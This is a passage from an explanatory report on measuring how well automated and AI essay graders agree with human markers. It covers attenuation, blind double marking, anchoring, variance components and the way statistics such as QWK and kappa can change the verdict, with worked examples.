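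Talmi may well be right. Errors in the human marks could explain such low slopes on their own only if the reliability of those marks were 0.25 to 0.30. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between markers of at least 0.47 for compulsory units in British psychology degrees, but lower ones for optional units. They acknowledge that they could not fully separate the models' faults from the markers' errors, because each assignment in their own study had only one official mark.

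### What the figure can show on its own

Testers can still compare two automated graders without a human–human figure if both mark the same essays and are compared with the same human marks. The unknown √reliability of the human marks then lowers both correlations by the same factor. If one automated grader gets 0.60 and the other gets 0.48, the first has a 25% higher correlation with the true scores, whatever the reliability, though with few essays the difference might be due to chance. In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, the automated graders were ranked correctly when they were all compared with the same pair of markers.

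Ranking automated graders by their correlation with human marks can mislead when those marks differ in reliability. A grader that correlates at 0.70 with human marks whose reliability is 0.90 has a correlation of 0.74 with the true scores. One that correlates at 0.60 with human marks whose reliability is 0.50 has a correlation of 0.85 with the true scores, so it is the better grader despite its lower machine–human figure. Published figures usually come from different essays and markers, so rankings compiled from separate papers are untrustworthy.

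Many testers try to allow for this by subtracting the machine–human correlation from the human–human correlation. If both correlations involve single markers, the sign of the difference shows whether the automated grader is above or below the human level. The size of the difference, however, cannot be compared across sets of essays. For the same simulated automated grader, it ranged from −0.05 to −0.30, depending only on the markers. When Loukina and colleagues ranked automated graders by this difference, some nearly perfect graders ranked below some medium ones.

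One recommended statistic is the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which estimates how much of the variation in true scores the automated marks account for. The calculation begins by subtracting the human markers' error variance from the average squared gap between the automated and human marks. In the four-essay table, every gap is 2, so the average squared gap is 4. Subtracting the marker's error variance, which is also 4, leaves 0, so the automated grader's PRMSE is 1, the maximum.

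The simulated automated grader had a true PRMSE of 0.80, and estimates of it stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 however erratic the markers were. The equivalent statistic without the correction ranged from 0.43 to 0.71. But the correction requires the markers' error variance, which nobody can estimate if each essay has only one mark. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on AI graders for schools, notes the same requirement. PRMSE therefore makes good use of a human–human comparison but still requires one.

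Readers can also detect an average difference in generosity without a human–human figure, because the markers' random errors cancel out over many essays. If those errors have a standard deviation of 2 marks, their average over 400 essays will typically be only 0.1 marks from zero. So if an AI's marks average three marks above the official ones, the AI is more generous than whoever set them. Times Higher Education reports that the AI models in its study typically gave higher average marks than people in all but one case, and this finding needs no correction for random error.

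*An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that errors of observation make a correlation too small, an effect called attenuation, and that collecting more observations doesn't correct it. With a million essays, a tester would have a very precise estimate that was still too low.

Even for generosity, we need a human comparison to judge whether the difference is unusual. In Ofqual's experiment, experienced examiners marked one AS history paper higher than the principal examiner did, by an average of 11% of the available marks. An AI that was 5% too generous on that paper would have been closer to the principal examiner's standard than the examiners were. If one marker supplied all the official marks, the difference might reflect that marker's severity rather than the AI's generosity.

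A more serious objection is that the official mark, however unreliable, appears on students' transcripts and decides whether they get into a course. The observed 0.60 is therefore the right figure for anyone who wants to know how well an AI would reproduce these marks. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* repeats a related caution from Muchinsky that the correction doesn't improve the quality of the measures or their power to predict anything. An AI with a corrected correlation of 0.85 will still disagree with the official marks as often as before.

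But schools and universities want to know what would happen if an AI marked the next set of essays instead of a person, and rarely need to reproduce marks they already have. Changing to a different person would change the marks too. In the class with a reliability of 0.5, an automated grader that returned true scores would typically differ from the official marks by 2 marks, and a second marker as good as the first would typically differ by 2.8. A student who lost marks because the university switched to the automated grader could fairly complain about the inconsistency, but switching to the second marker would have caused more. The university can measure how much its markers differ only by having a second person mark some of the essays.

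### Borrowing a human–human figure

Taking the human–human figure from another study saves the cost of double marking, but that figure may not apply to the essays being graded. Even the same markers can have a different reliability with a different class, and a new mark scheme or differently trained markers would change it again.

Human–human correlations can vary a lot even within one project. Loukina and colleagues report a range of 0.63 to 0.85 across the eight essay questions in ASAP. Suppose an automated grader had a correlation of 0.60 with a marker on a ninth question, which had no human–human figure. If the human–human correlation were assumed to be 0.63, the grader would seem almost as good as a marker, with an estimated correlation with the true scores of 0.76 against the marker's 0.79. If it were assumed to be 0.85, the grader would seem much worse, at 0.65 against 0.92.

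A range of published human–human figures is safer than a single one, and is sometimes enough to judge a grader. For psychology degrees in Britain, Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between first and second markers from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units. An automated grader that got 0.30 on a similar compulsory unit would very probably be worse than a second marker, because 0.30 is below the whole range. At 0.60 it could be better or worse, and the tester would need a second human mark for some of the essays, though not necessarily all. Casabianca and colleagues estimated the human–human correlation from a random sample of 568 of 11,532 test takers whose essays had a second human mark.

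A machine–human correlation is therefore informative on its own, but only as a lower limit on how closely the automated marks follow the true scores. Without a human–human figure for comparable marks, it can't show whether an automated grader marks better or worse than another person would. The human–human figure matters less when the machine–human correlation is very high or very low. A correlation of 0.95 means that the automated marks correlate with the true scores at 0.95 or more, so little uncertainty remains. A correlation of 0.10 would match a human marker only if two human markers also correlated at 0.10, and even without guidance, the readers in Diederich and colleagues' study correlated at 0.31. But 0.60 is well within the range found between human markers, so an automated grader with that correlation could be better than a human marker or much worse.

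## How to measure agreement between human markers

To measure how well human markers agree, the tester draws a sample of essays, then chooses and trains the markers. At least two of them mark each essay without seeing each other's marks, and the tester saves every original mark before anyone discusses it. A mistake at any step can distort the result. If the measured agreement is too high, the automated grader will look worse than it is, and if it is too low, the grader will look better.

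Bramley lists questions to settle before measuring agreement, including whether a known correct mark exists, whether the comparison covers one question or a whole test, and how widely the result should apply. For an automated grader, most of the answers depend on whom it would replace. If it might replace one of the thirty tutors who mark a university's first-year history essays, the baseline should show how well any two of those tutors agree on those essays.

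### Drawing the essays

The simplest approach is to take a random sample of the essays that the automated grader would mark. A large enough sample will cover the range of marks in the right proportions and include the awkward essays that markers meet in practice.

Hand-picked essays can make agreement look higher or lower than it is, as Rhead and colleagues explain in a 2016 report on seeds, the pre-marked answers that exam boards use to check examiners. If the seeds for a ten-mark question all deserve between 3 and 7 marks, the data don't measure how well examiners agree on very good or very bad answers. If the seeds for a long question are all blank, agreement will be perfect because everyone gives them zero. Senior examiners may also choose many difficult seeds to check that examiners understand the mark scheme, which will understate agreement on ordinary answers.

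Taking equal numbers of essays from each part of the mark range guarantees some excellent and some terrible essays, but it also gives the sample a wider spread of marks than the real essays have. This raises reliability even though the markers are no better. Doubling the variance of the true scores, for example, would raise a reliability of 0.60 to 0.75. A tester can still take extra essays from the extremes, but must then weight the results so that each part of the range counts in proportion to its share of the real essays.

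The sample should also include every task, because agreement on one task is a poor guide to agreement on another, as the ASAP dataset showed. Testers should calculate agreement separately for each task before combining the results. If essays on one task usually get much higher marks than essays on another, two markers will seem to agree well across all the essays even if they can hardly tell better essays from worse ones within each task.

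### Choosing and training the markers

The markers should be like those the automated grader would replace. Using the most experienced staff sets the wrong standard if tutors do most of the marking. Pairing experts with novices gives a figure that describes neither group. For example, if the variance of the essays' true scores is 0.60, and the variance of marking errors is 0.20 for experts and 0.60 for novices, two experts' marks will correlate at 0.75, two novices' at 0.50, and an expert's with a novice's at 0.61. A standard of 0.61 is too low for a grader that would replace experts and too high for one that would replace novices.

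Experienced markers do not always agree more closely with others. In *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, Vidal Rodeiro (2007) had examiners re-mark 200 GCSE English scripts, each marked out of 40, without seeing the original marks. The assistant examiners' marks differed from the originals by 4.5 marks on average. The senior or more experienced examiners' marks differed by 5.6, probably in part because they were more generous. Their average was about three marks above the original average. Each group contained only two people, so one unusually generous examiner could explain much of this result. A tester can reduce that risk by drawing several markers at random from the normal pool.

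There is also little reason to pair harsh markers with lenient ones. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes an experiment by Fearnley in which examiners marked 100 scripts from English and business studies exams. Averaging two examiners' marks gave a result slightly closer to the senior examiner's mark, and the improvement was greater for randomly chosen pairs than for pairs Fearnley had selected in advance. In a baseline study, deliberate pairing would also hide the differences in severity that students face when their work goes to whichever marker is free.

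Markers in an agreement study should get the same training as markers of live exams. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, describe how one exam board prepared its examiners. The examiners first marked samples of students' work and received feedback from the principal examiner. They then marked practice sets, which team leaders checked before letting them start. A human baseline for that board's exams should come from markers who have completed the same steps.

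If a department normally emails its tutors a mark scheme and gives them no training, the tutors in its baseline study should also get only the mark scheme. A day of special training would probably make them agree more closely than usual, so the benchmark would not reflect the department's normal marking. But a department that is deciding whether to buy an automated grader or pay for better training would need to measure agreement among trained markers too.

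### Marking blind

Each marker should receive a copy of the essay without anyone else's marks, comments or underlining. Vidal Rodeiro's experiment shows how much this matters. It also included 200 Classical Greek scripts, marked out of 60. Two senior or experienced examiners each re-marked 100 of them blind and another 100 with the original examiner's marks and comments visible. Two assistant examiners re-marked the scripts blind.

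| Second marking of Classical Greek scripts | Average gap from original mark | Same mark | Within one mark | Correlation with original marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant examiners, blind | 2.2 marks | 16% | 43% | 0.95 |
| Experienced examiners, blind | 2.0 marks | 17% | 45% | 0.96 |
| Experienced examiners, original marks visible | 0.7 marks | 50% | 87% | 0.99 |

The same experienced examiners agreed exactly with the original marks on 17% of scripts when marking blind and on 50% when they could see those marks. An automated grader that gave 17% of these scripts their original mark would match the examiners' blind marking but fall far short of the 50% baseline. The correlation changed much less because it was already close to its maximum.

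Vidal Rodeiro offers two explanations. The examiners may have been unable to ignore the earlier judgement, or the comments may have pointed out features of the answer that they would otherwise have missed. In the second case, visible comments might lead to better marks. But under either explanation, the second mark depends partly on the first, so their agreement does not show what two people would decide independently.

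Anchoring is psychologists' term for the tendency to keep a judgment close to a number seen earlier. In *Are Moderators Moderate?*, Garry, McCool and O'Neill (2005) tested for it in the marking of university politics exams. They found that moderators, who start from the first marker's grade, change it by less than the typical difference between two independent markers' grades. They concluded that double-blind marking is more objective and reliable, though it costs much more to administer.

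Anchoring also matters when the first mark comes from an AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, an experiment published in PNAS Nexus, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. They told some teachers, chosen at random, that the mark came from a colleague and told the others that it came from an AI.

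They also varied the work. In one version, four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved 8 and the existing mark was too harsh. In the other, only one was correct, so the work deserved 2 and the existing mark was too generous. A checklist showed the teachers which answers were correct. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

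When the existing mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 marks from the fair mark, compared with 1.58 for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' region, subject and background, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 marks, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the existing mark was too generous, the average distance was 1.93 marks with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

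They attribute the effect mainly to teachers' belief that a harsh AI is competent. This explanation is less convincing than the main result, because the teachers answered questions about competence only after marking the work, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague.

Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), a commentary on British higher education, argues that once an academic has a number, "disagreeing with it becomes work". It concludes from the Greek experiment that deference to AI hurts students. That is a reasonable description of the AI label's effect. But teachers were further from the fair mark when the existing mark was too generous, whichever label they saw, so visible marks may also help weak students.

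The experiment can't show how strong anchoring is overall, because every teacher saw a mark of 5 and there was no control group. The checklist also made the fair mark much easier to find than it would be for an essay. Goulas and colleagues think the ambiguity of real grading could make teachers either rely more on the AI or judge more independently.

When human marks serve as a baseline, no marker should see the automated grader's mark before giving their own. Williamson notes that people who review an AI's marks risk anchoring on them, and that they avoid this by marking in parallel with the AI.

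### Saving the original marks

Universities often have a second person look at some of the essays, but the records may be useless as a baseline. One reason is that the second person may be a moderator, who checks the first marker's work without marking it afresh. Durham University's *Moderation Examples* describes a moderator, Anne, who would have given different marks to several essays in her sample. She leaves the first marker's marks unchanged because she recognises that they are fully justifiable, which is what Durham wants moderators to do. A tester who treated those unchanged marks as a second set of marks would find perfect agreement, even though Anne and the first marker disagreed about several essays.

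Even when two people mark independently, the department may keep only the marks they agree on afterwards. UWE, a university in Bristol, suggests one procedure to its staff in which two markers work without seeing each other's marks, then meet to agree a mark for each student and upload one set of agreed marks. An essay given 52 and 68 could then be uploaded as 60, and so could an essay given 59 and 61.

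A resolved score is the single official mark that results from combining or adjudicating several marks. Nobody can reconstruct the original marks from it, and it isn't always their average. In Vidal Rodeiro's experiment, the principal examiner settled 16 large disagreements over Classical Greek scripts, and only 4 of the final marks equalled the average of the two earlier ones. Rhead and colleagues mention another rule, under which the student gets the higher mark unless the two are too far apart.

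The remedy is to record each person's mark before they talk. The record should also include the essay, task, marker and date, and the marks for each criterion if the scheme has them. Markers can then discuss the essays as usual, and students can still receive the agreed marks.

### Three designs

For most purposes, the most useful design is to double mark a random sample. Some exam boards do this for longer answers, sending randomly chosen responses to two randomly paired examiners. Each pair of marks shows how much a student's mark depends on which examiner they get. The design also takes little marking, since 200 essays need only 400 marks, however many people share the work. Its main weakness is that it gives little information about each marker, who may have only a few essays in common with any one colleague.

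Checking markers against a definitive mark measures how closely they follow the senior examiner, not how closely they agree with each other. It is the right human baseline if the tester will also compare the automated grader with the definitive mark. But few essays have a definitive mark, so even a large set of marks may cover only a few answers. For the 2011 geography paper that Baird and colleagues studied, the board had 130 seeds (answers with definitive marks), each marked by about 22 examiners. That gave more than 2,800 marks, but only about 11 answers for each of the paper's 12 part-questions. The researchers concluded that such small, non-random samples could not give a sound estimate of how reliably the exam measured its candidates.

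The two marks may also not be independent. Rhead and colleagues point out that boards may check an examiner with seeds whose definitive marks that examiner helped to set or has already seen in feedback. A tester using this design should exclude those examiners.

In a fully crossed design, every marker marks every essay. Holmes and colleagues used this design, with teams of up to eight examiners each marking the same 100 scripts. With eight examiners, the tester can compare all 28 pairs and see who is severe, because everyone has marked the same work. Dagorn, Parkes and Prati applied the same idea in *Teachers' leniency*, where more than 1,600 French teachers independently graded a common set of fictitious student transcripts. Each transcript received hundreds of grades, so the researchers could separate differences between students from differences between teachers.

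With eight markers, a fully crossed design for 200 essays needs 1,600 marks, four times as many as double marking. A tester can get some of the benefit with fewer marks by double marking a random sample and also having everyone mark the same ten essays. The ten shared essays add at most 80 marks.

To measure how well markers agree, a tester needs to double mark only a sample of scripts. Exam boards have good reasons not to double mark every script as a way of giving students more reliable marks. Ofqual counted about 16 million GCSE and A-level scripts in summer 2012 and noted that double marking them all would require twice as many examiners, when boards already struggled to recruit enough. It also found that recent studies showed only small gains in reliability from double marking.

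### Splitting the variation

A single agreement figure mixes differences in markers' severity with disagreements about particular essays. Generalizability theory separates them by dividing the variation in marks into parts called variance components. In the simplest version, each mark is the sum of the overall average, the essay's quality, the marker's severity, and a residual that contains everything else.

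Suppose two markers mark the same 100 essays on a six-point scale. The tester puts their marks in two columns of a spreadsheet and makes three calculations.

- The covariance of the two columns is 0.60. The markers' errors are unrelated, so only the quality of the essays makes both columns rise and fall together, and 0.60 is the essay variance.
- The differences between the two marks for each essay have a variance of 0.60. Both markers contribute equally to this, so the residual variance is half of it, or 0.30.
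- The markers' averages differ by 0.45. Half the square of this gap is 0.10. Subtracting the residual variance divided by the number of essays, which is 0.003, removes the part that chance would produce and leaves a severity variance of about 0.10.

The total variance is 1.00, so 60% of the variation comes from the essays, 10% from severity and 30% from the residual. The tester can now calculate reliability for any number of markers, *n*, whose marks the department might average:

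reliability for ranking = essay variance / (essay variance + residual variance/*n*)

reliability for absolute marks = essay variance / (essay variance + severity variance/*n* + residual variance/*n*)

| Markers per essay | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for absolute marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The figure of 0.67 for one marker applies if the same person marks every essay and only the rank order of the essays matters. If there is a pass mark, or if several tutors divide the essays between them, how severely each marker grades also matters, and 0.60 is the right figure.

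Adding a second marker improves reliability more than adding a third or fourth. Ofqual's review reports that Lucas found the same pattern in 1971 with biology scripts. It also describes an experiment by Head in which four teachers marked biology answers. Their marks correlated at 0.64 on average, and at 0.84 when Head averaged the teachers' marks in pairs. The formula for ranking predicts only 0.78, perhaps because some of the pairs Head compared shared a teacher.

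The formula may also explain why later studies found smaller gains. If one marker's reliability is 0.95, a second marker can raise it only to 0.97. Many modern exams consist largely of short questions, on which examiners already agree well.

The residual combines two kinds of disagreement. A marker may consistently like an essay more than others do, or may have been careless on that occasion. To separate them, markers would have to mark some essays twice, long enough apart to forget their first marks. If the exam has several tasks, the tester can also estimate how much the tasks differ in difficulty and whether some markers are harsh only on certain tasks. Baird and colleagues use this fuller analysis, which lets testers predict whether an exam would gain more from extra markers or extra tasks.

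Many-facet Rasch models place essays, markers and tasks on one scale, measured in logits, and use it to predict the odds that an essay gets a particular mark rather than the one below. The odds rise with the quality of the essay and fall with the severity of the marker and the difficulty of the task. If an essay is equally likely to get a 3 or a 4 from an average marker, a marker who is one logit more severe will choose the 4 over the 3 only 27% of the time. These models can correct marks for severity even if each marker has seen only some of the essays, but the markers must be linked by essays in common. The models also assume that a harsh marker is about equally harsh on everything.

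This assumption seems to have failed in the geography and psychology exams that Baird and colleagues analysed, where an unusually high proportion of candidates had marks that did not fit the Rasch model. The Rasch analysis indicated clear differences between markers and low reliability, but in analyses using generalizability theory and a third method, differences in severity were modest compared with other sources of variation. Variance components are usually the better starting point for a human baseline because they describe the marks students actually receive rather than corrected marks.

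### How many essays and how many markers

The human–human figure is an estimate from a sample, so it needs a confidence interval. For a correlation *r* from *n* essays, the usual method for a 95% interval is to convert *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and convert the two results back into correlations. For a correlation of 0.70 with 100 essays, *z* is 0.867 and the margin is 0.199, which gives limits of 0.668 and 1.066. Converting these back gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.79.

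| Double-marked essays | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.76 |
| 500 | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many essays. Fifty essays are enough to show that markers agree better than chance, but not to tell good agreement from mediocre. The table applies to each task separately, so a tester who wants figures for five tasks would need 500 essays, 100 for each, to get intervals as wide as the one for 100.

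Only essays with two human marks count towards the measures of agreement between human markers. Running the automated grader on another 10,000 essays would make the estimate of machine–human agreement more precise without doing the same for the human baseline.

The number of markers matters as well. If the same two people mark all 500 essays, the interval of 0.65 to 0.74 describes only those two people, and another pair might agree much better or worse. Estimates of severity are especially weak with few markers. The severity variance of 0.10 in the earlier example came from a single gap between two people, so it is little better than a guess. Even with ten markers who each mark many essays, the true spread of severity in the whole pool could be from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. For a fixed budget, it is therefore better to have ten people mark 40 essays each than two people mark 200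 each.

### A department that has only single marks

A department with one mark per essay can't use its records to measure how well human markers agree, however many essays it has. Baird and colleagues explain that when each candidate has only one marker, the data don't show how much the marker affected the result. But the existing marks can serve as one of the two sets needed, so the department has to pay for only one more.

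The adequate design that takes the least staff time starts with a random sample of about 200 recent essays, covering every type that the automated grader would mark. The department removes names, marks and comments, then sends each essay to a second marker, chosen at random from the staff who normally mark that kind of work, other than the first marker. The automated grader marks the same 200 essays. Vidal Rodeiro's examiners marked five or six scripts an hour, so 200 essays would take 33 to 40 hours at that speed, or about five hours each for eight people. Long coursework essays would take more time.

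The existing marks must be the ones that the first marker gave before any moderation. If a moderator changed some of them and the department has lost the originals, two new people should mark those essays blind. Leaving those essays out would make agreement look higher than it is, because moderators are most likely to change marks that another marker would also have disputed.

Using old marks has two drawbacks. The second marker knows that no student's result depends on the new mark, and may take less care than the first. Standards may also have changed since the first marking, so if the new marks are two points lower on average, the second markers are not necessarily more severe. Choosing essays from the latest term makes such a change less likely. A department that is still worried could have two new people mark a few dozen of the essays and check whether they agree with each other about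 as well as the new marks agree with the old ones.

If 40 hours is too much, 100 essays may be enough to rule out a bad grader. If the human–human correlation is 0.70 and the machine–human correlation is 0.30, 100 essays are enough to show which is higher. If the machine–human correlation is 0.65, the department would need more essays, and even 200 might not be enough.

Departments that already have a second person mark some essays blind can collect the data with little more work than keeping an extra column in a spreadsheet. They need to choose at least part of that sample at random, rather than only fails and borderline cases, and save both marks before the markers meet. With 100 such essays a year, a department would have 300 pairs of marks after three years.

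## Choosing the agreement statistic and applying it equally to both comparisons

Once two people and an automated grader have marked the same essays, the tester needs one figure for human–human agreement and one for machine–human agreement. Several statistics are in common use, and the choice between them can decide whether the automated grader looks better or worse than a second marker. The comparison is also misleading if the tester measures the automated grader against one kind of human mark and the human markers against another. A well-known contest in 2012 had both problems.

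### One hundred essays marked three times

Suppose two human markers, A and B, and an automated grader each mark the same 100 essays on a scale from 1 to 4. This table shows how many essays received each combination of marks from A and B. For example, 11 essays received a 2 from A and a 3 from B.

| | B gave 1 | B gave 2 | B gave 3 | B gave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gave 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A gave 2 | 4 | 24 | 11 | 1 |
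| A gave 3 | 0 | 11 | 24 | 5 |
| A gave 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The same count for A and the automated grader looks like this.

| | Grader gave 1 | Grader gave 2 | Grader gave 3 | Grader gave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gave 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| A gave 2 | 0 | 29 | 11 | 0 |
| A gave 3 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| A gave 4 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

A and B each gave 20 essays a 1 or a 4, the lowest and highest marks on the scale. The automated grader gave only two essays either mark.

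**Exact agreement**, the share of essays on the diagonal of the table, is 58% for the two markers and 61% for A and the automated grader. It ignores the size of disagreements and includes some agreement that would occur by chance.

**Adjacent agreement** usually means the share of essays on which the marks are the same or one apart, though some authors count only those exactly one apart. By the usual definition, it is 98% in both comparisons. High figures are easy to reach on a short scale, as with the random marks in the earlier example. A program that gave every essay a 2 would be within one mark of A on 90% of these essays.

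**Mean absolute error** is the average size of the gap between two marks, ignoring its direction. It is 0.44 marks between A and B, and 0.41 between A and the automated grader. Teachers can understand it at once, but an error of 0.44 marks is large on a four-point scale and trivial on a hundred-point one. It also favours a grader whose marks are bunched in the middle of the scale.

**Standardised mean difference** measures how much more harshly or generously one marker grades than another. The tester subtracts one average mark from the other and divides by the standard deviation of the marks, usually the human ones. The two human markers have the same average, so their standardised mean difference is 0. The automated grader's average is 0.01 marks higher than A's, and A's standard deviation is 0.81, which gives 0.01. A value near zero shows only that the averages are close, so the grader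 could still be too generous to half the students and too harsh to the other half.

**Pearson correlation**, the kind of correlation used so far, is 0.63 for the two markers and 0.56 for A and the automated grader. It is unaffected by differences in severity, as the earlier example of five essays showed, or in spread. A grader's marks could all fall between 2.4 and 2.6 and still correlate perfectly with A's.

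**Cohen's kappa**, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects exact agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each gave the same number of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s but assigned them to essays at random. For A and B it is 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1², or 34%, so kappa is (0.58 − 0.34)/0.66 = 0.36. The automated grader concentrates its marks on the scores A gives most often, which raises chance agreement to 39%. Its kappa is therefore also 0.36, even though its exact agreement is higher. Kappa ignores the size of a disagreement, which is a serious fault when the categories are ordered, as marks are.

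**Quadratic weighted kappa** keeps the correction for chance and also takes account of size. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, a 2025 research synthesis, found it to be the most common statistic in studies of language models that mark essays. Its formula is:

QWK = 1 − (sum of *w* × *O*) / (sum of *w* × *E*), where *w* = (*i* − *j*)² / (*L* − 1)²

The sums run over every cell of the table. *O* is the number of essays to which one marker gave *i* and the other gave *j*, *E* is the number expected by chance, and *L* is the number of marks on the scale. A disagreement of two marks counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

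The term (*L* − 1)² appears in both sums and cancels, so QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the marks to the average squared gap expected by chance. The chance figure is the sum of the variances of the two sets of marks, plus the square of the difference between their averages. For A and B, the actual figure is 0.48 and the chance figure is 1.30, so QWK is 1 − 0.48/1.30 = 0.63. For A and the automated grader, it is 1 − 0.45/0.94 = 0.52.

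QWK penalises differences in severity between markers as well as disagreement about the order of the essays. In the earlier example of five essays, A's correlation was higher with B, the generous marker, but A's QWK is higher with C (0.9) than with B (0.8). However, a low QWK doesn't show which of the two kinds of disagreement caused it.

**Intraclass correlation** estimates reliability directly. It has several versions, including a consistency version, which corresponds to the reliability for ranking in the earlier spreadsheet example, and an absolute-agreement version, which corresponds to the reliability for absolute marks. For A and the marker who was always two marks more generous, the consistency version is 1 and the absolute-agreement version is 0.83, so a figure is hard to interpret unless the author names the version. In the 100-essay example, the absolute-agreement version is 0.63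 for the two markers and 0.52 for A and the automated grader, the same values as QWK.

Intraclass correlation can also handle any number of markers, whereas kappa and QWK compare two at a time. For more than two markers, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, suggest calculating QWK for each pair and averaging the results.

### Why the verdict changes

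| Statistic | A and B | A and automated grader | Which looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 58% | 61% | Automated grader |
| Mean absolute error | 0.44 | 0.41 | Automated grader |
| Exact or adjacent agreement | 98% | 98% | Level |
| Standardised mean difference | 0.00 | 0.01 | Level |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.36 | Level |
| Pearson correlation | 0.63 | 0.56 | Marker B |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | 0.63 | 0.52 | Marker B |
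| QWK | 0.63 | 0.52 | Marker B |

An honest vendor could report the top row and an honest critic the bottom one, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly.

The automated grader does well on exact agreement because 80 of A's 100 marks are 2s or 3s, and the grader gives almost only those marks. It therefore misses most of the essays at the ends of the scale. A gave ten essays a 1. B gave six of those a 1 too, but the automated grader gave only one of them a 1. Of the ten essays A gave a 4, B matched four and the automated grader matched one. These errors involve few essays and are mostly off by a single mark, so they barely affect exact agreement or mean absolute error.

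They matter more for QWK because it compares the average squared gap between two sets of marks with the gap expected by chance. The automated grader's average squared gap from A is slightly smaller than B's, at 0.45 against 0.48. But marks bunched in the middle would be fairly close to A's even if the grader assigned them to essays at random, so its chance gap is much smaller too, at 0.94 against 1.30. The grader's actual gap is therefore a larger fraction of its chance gap than B's is, which gives it a lower QWK.

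A formula that Uto uses shows how much of the gap comes from spread. QWK is the correlation multiplied by a penalty for unequal averages and spreads:

QWK ≈ correlation × 2*s*₁*s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of marks, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their averages. A and B have the same average and spread, so there is no penalty. For A and the automated grader, the multiplier is 0.92, which reduces a correlation of 0.56 to a QWK of 0.52. About 0.07 of the 0.11 gap between the two QWKs therefore comes from the difference in correlation, and only 0.04 from the penalty. Stretching the automated marks would recover at most that 0.04.

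Even a perfect grader would bunch its marks somewhat, so the automated grader's slope should be compared with a second marker's. The automated grader fails this test, because its marks have a slope of 0.38 when plotted against A's, while B's have a slope of 0.63.

The automated grader might still be good enough if the college only wants to know who passed. With a pass mark of 3, it makes the same decision as A on 77 essays, and B does so on 76. But the automated grader is nearly useless for finding the weakest writers to give them extra teaching, because it misses nine of the ten whom A would choose.

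The tester should therefore choose the statistic to fit the use, before seeing the results. For a pass mark, the natural choice is the share of students who get the same decision, and for a competition it is a correlation. For ordinary marking, QWK is reasonable if the tester also reports the difference in averages. Doewes and colleagues urge testers to look at the full table of marks and not rely on QWK alone. Publishing that table is even better, because readers can then calculate whichever statistic they need.

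A QWK from a sample also needs a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the original essays, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) did this 2,000 times for each pair of human markers, then compared each model's QWK with the highest upper limit for any pair. The paper notes that this comparison is not a significance test, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the model's QWK. It also resampled criteria individually, although several came from the same answer and were probably related.

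It is better to resample whole essays, recalculate both QWKs each time and record the difference between them. With only 100 essays, the gap of 0.11 between B and the automated grader could easily be due to chance.

### How the scale and the spread of marks move QWK

QWK can change a lot without any change in how well people mark. Doewes and colleagues give an example in which one marker gives three essays 1, 2 and 3, and the other gives them 2, 1 and 3, for a QWK of 0.50. If both had given the last essay a 4, the QWK would be nearly 0.79, although they would still disagree about the same two essays by the same amount. The third essay's score would be further from the others, so the gaps expected by chance would be larger and the actual gaps would be smaller by comparison.

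They describe this as an effect of the rating scale, but the number of marks on the scale, *L*, has no effect in itself, because (*L* − 1)² cancels in the formula for QWK. Adding a mark of 5 that nobody used would leave QWK unchanged. A longer scale matters when markers use the extra marks to record finer differences and spread their marks out.

If the college in the 100-essay example shortens its scale to pass or fail, for instance, exact agreement between A and B rises from 58% to 76%, but QWK falls from 0.63 to 0.52. Their judgements haven't changed, but the shorter scale drops the distinction between a 1 and a 2, on which they agreed rather well. The automated grader's QWK rises slightly, to 0.54, so it now appears to beat B.

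Brenner and Kliebsch (1996) found that QWK tends to increase with the number of categories while unweighted kappa decreases, and that QWK changes most between two and five categories. Many essay scales are in or near that range.

Doewes and colleagues then tested the effect on real essays from ASAP. They combined the two markers' scores in three ways, by taking the higher one, the mean or the sum, and trained graders to predict each. For their best type of grader on question 1, QWK was 0.71 with the mean and 0.78 with the sum. The sum gave the highest QWK on all six questions they tested. Since the sum of two marks is twice their mean, the difference probably comes from rounding the mean to a whole mark. A researcher could therefore report a higher QWK by adding the marks instead of averaging them.

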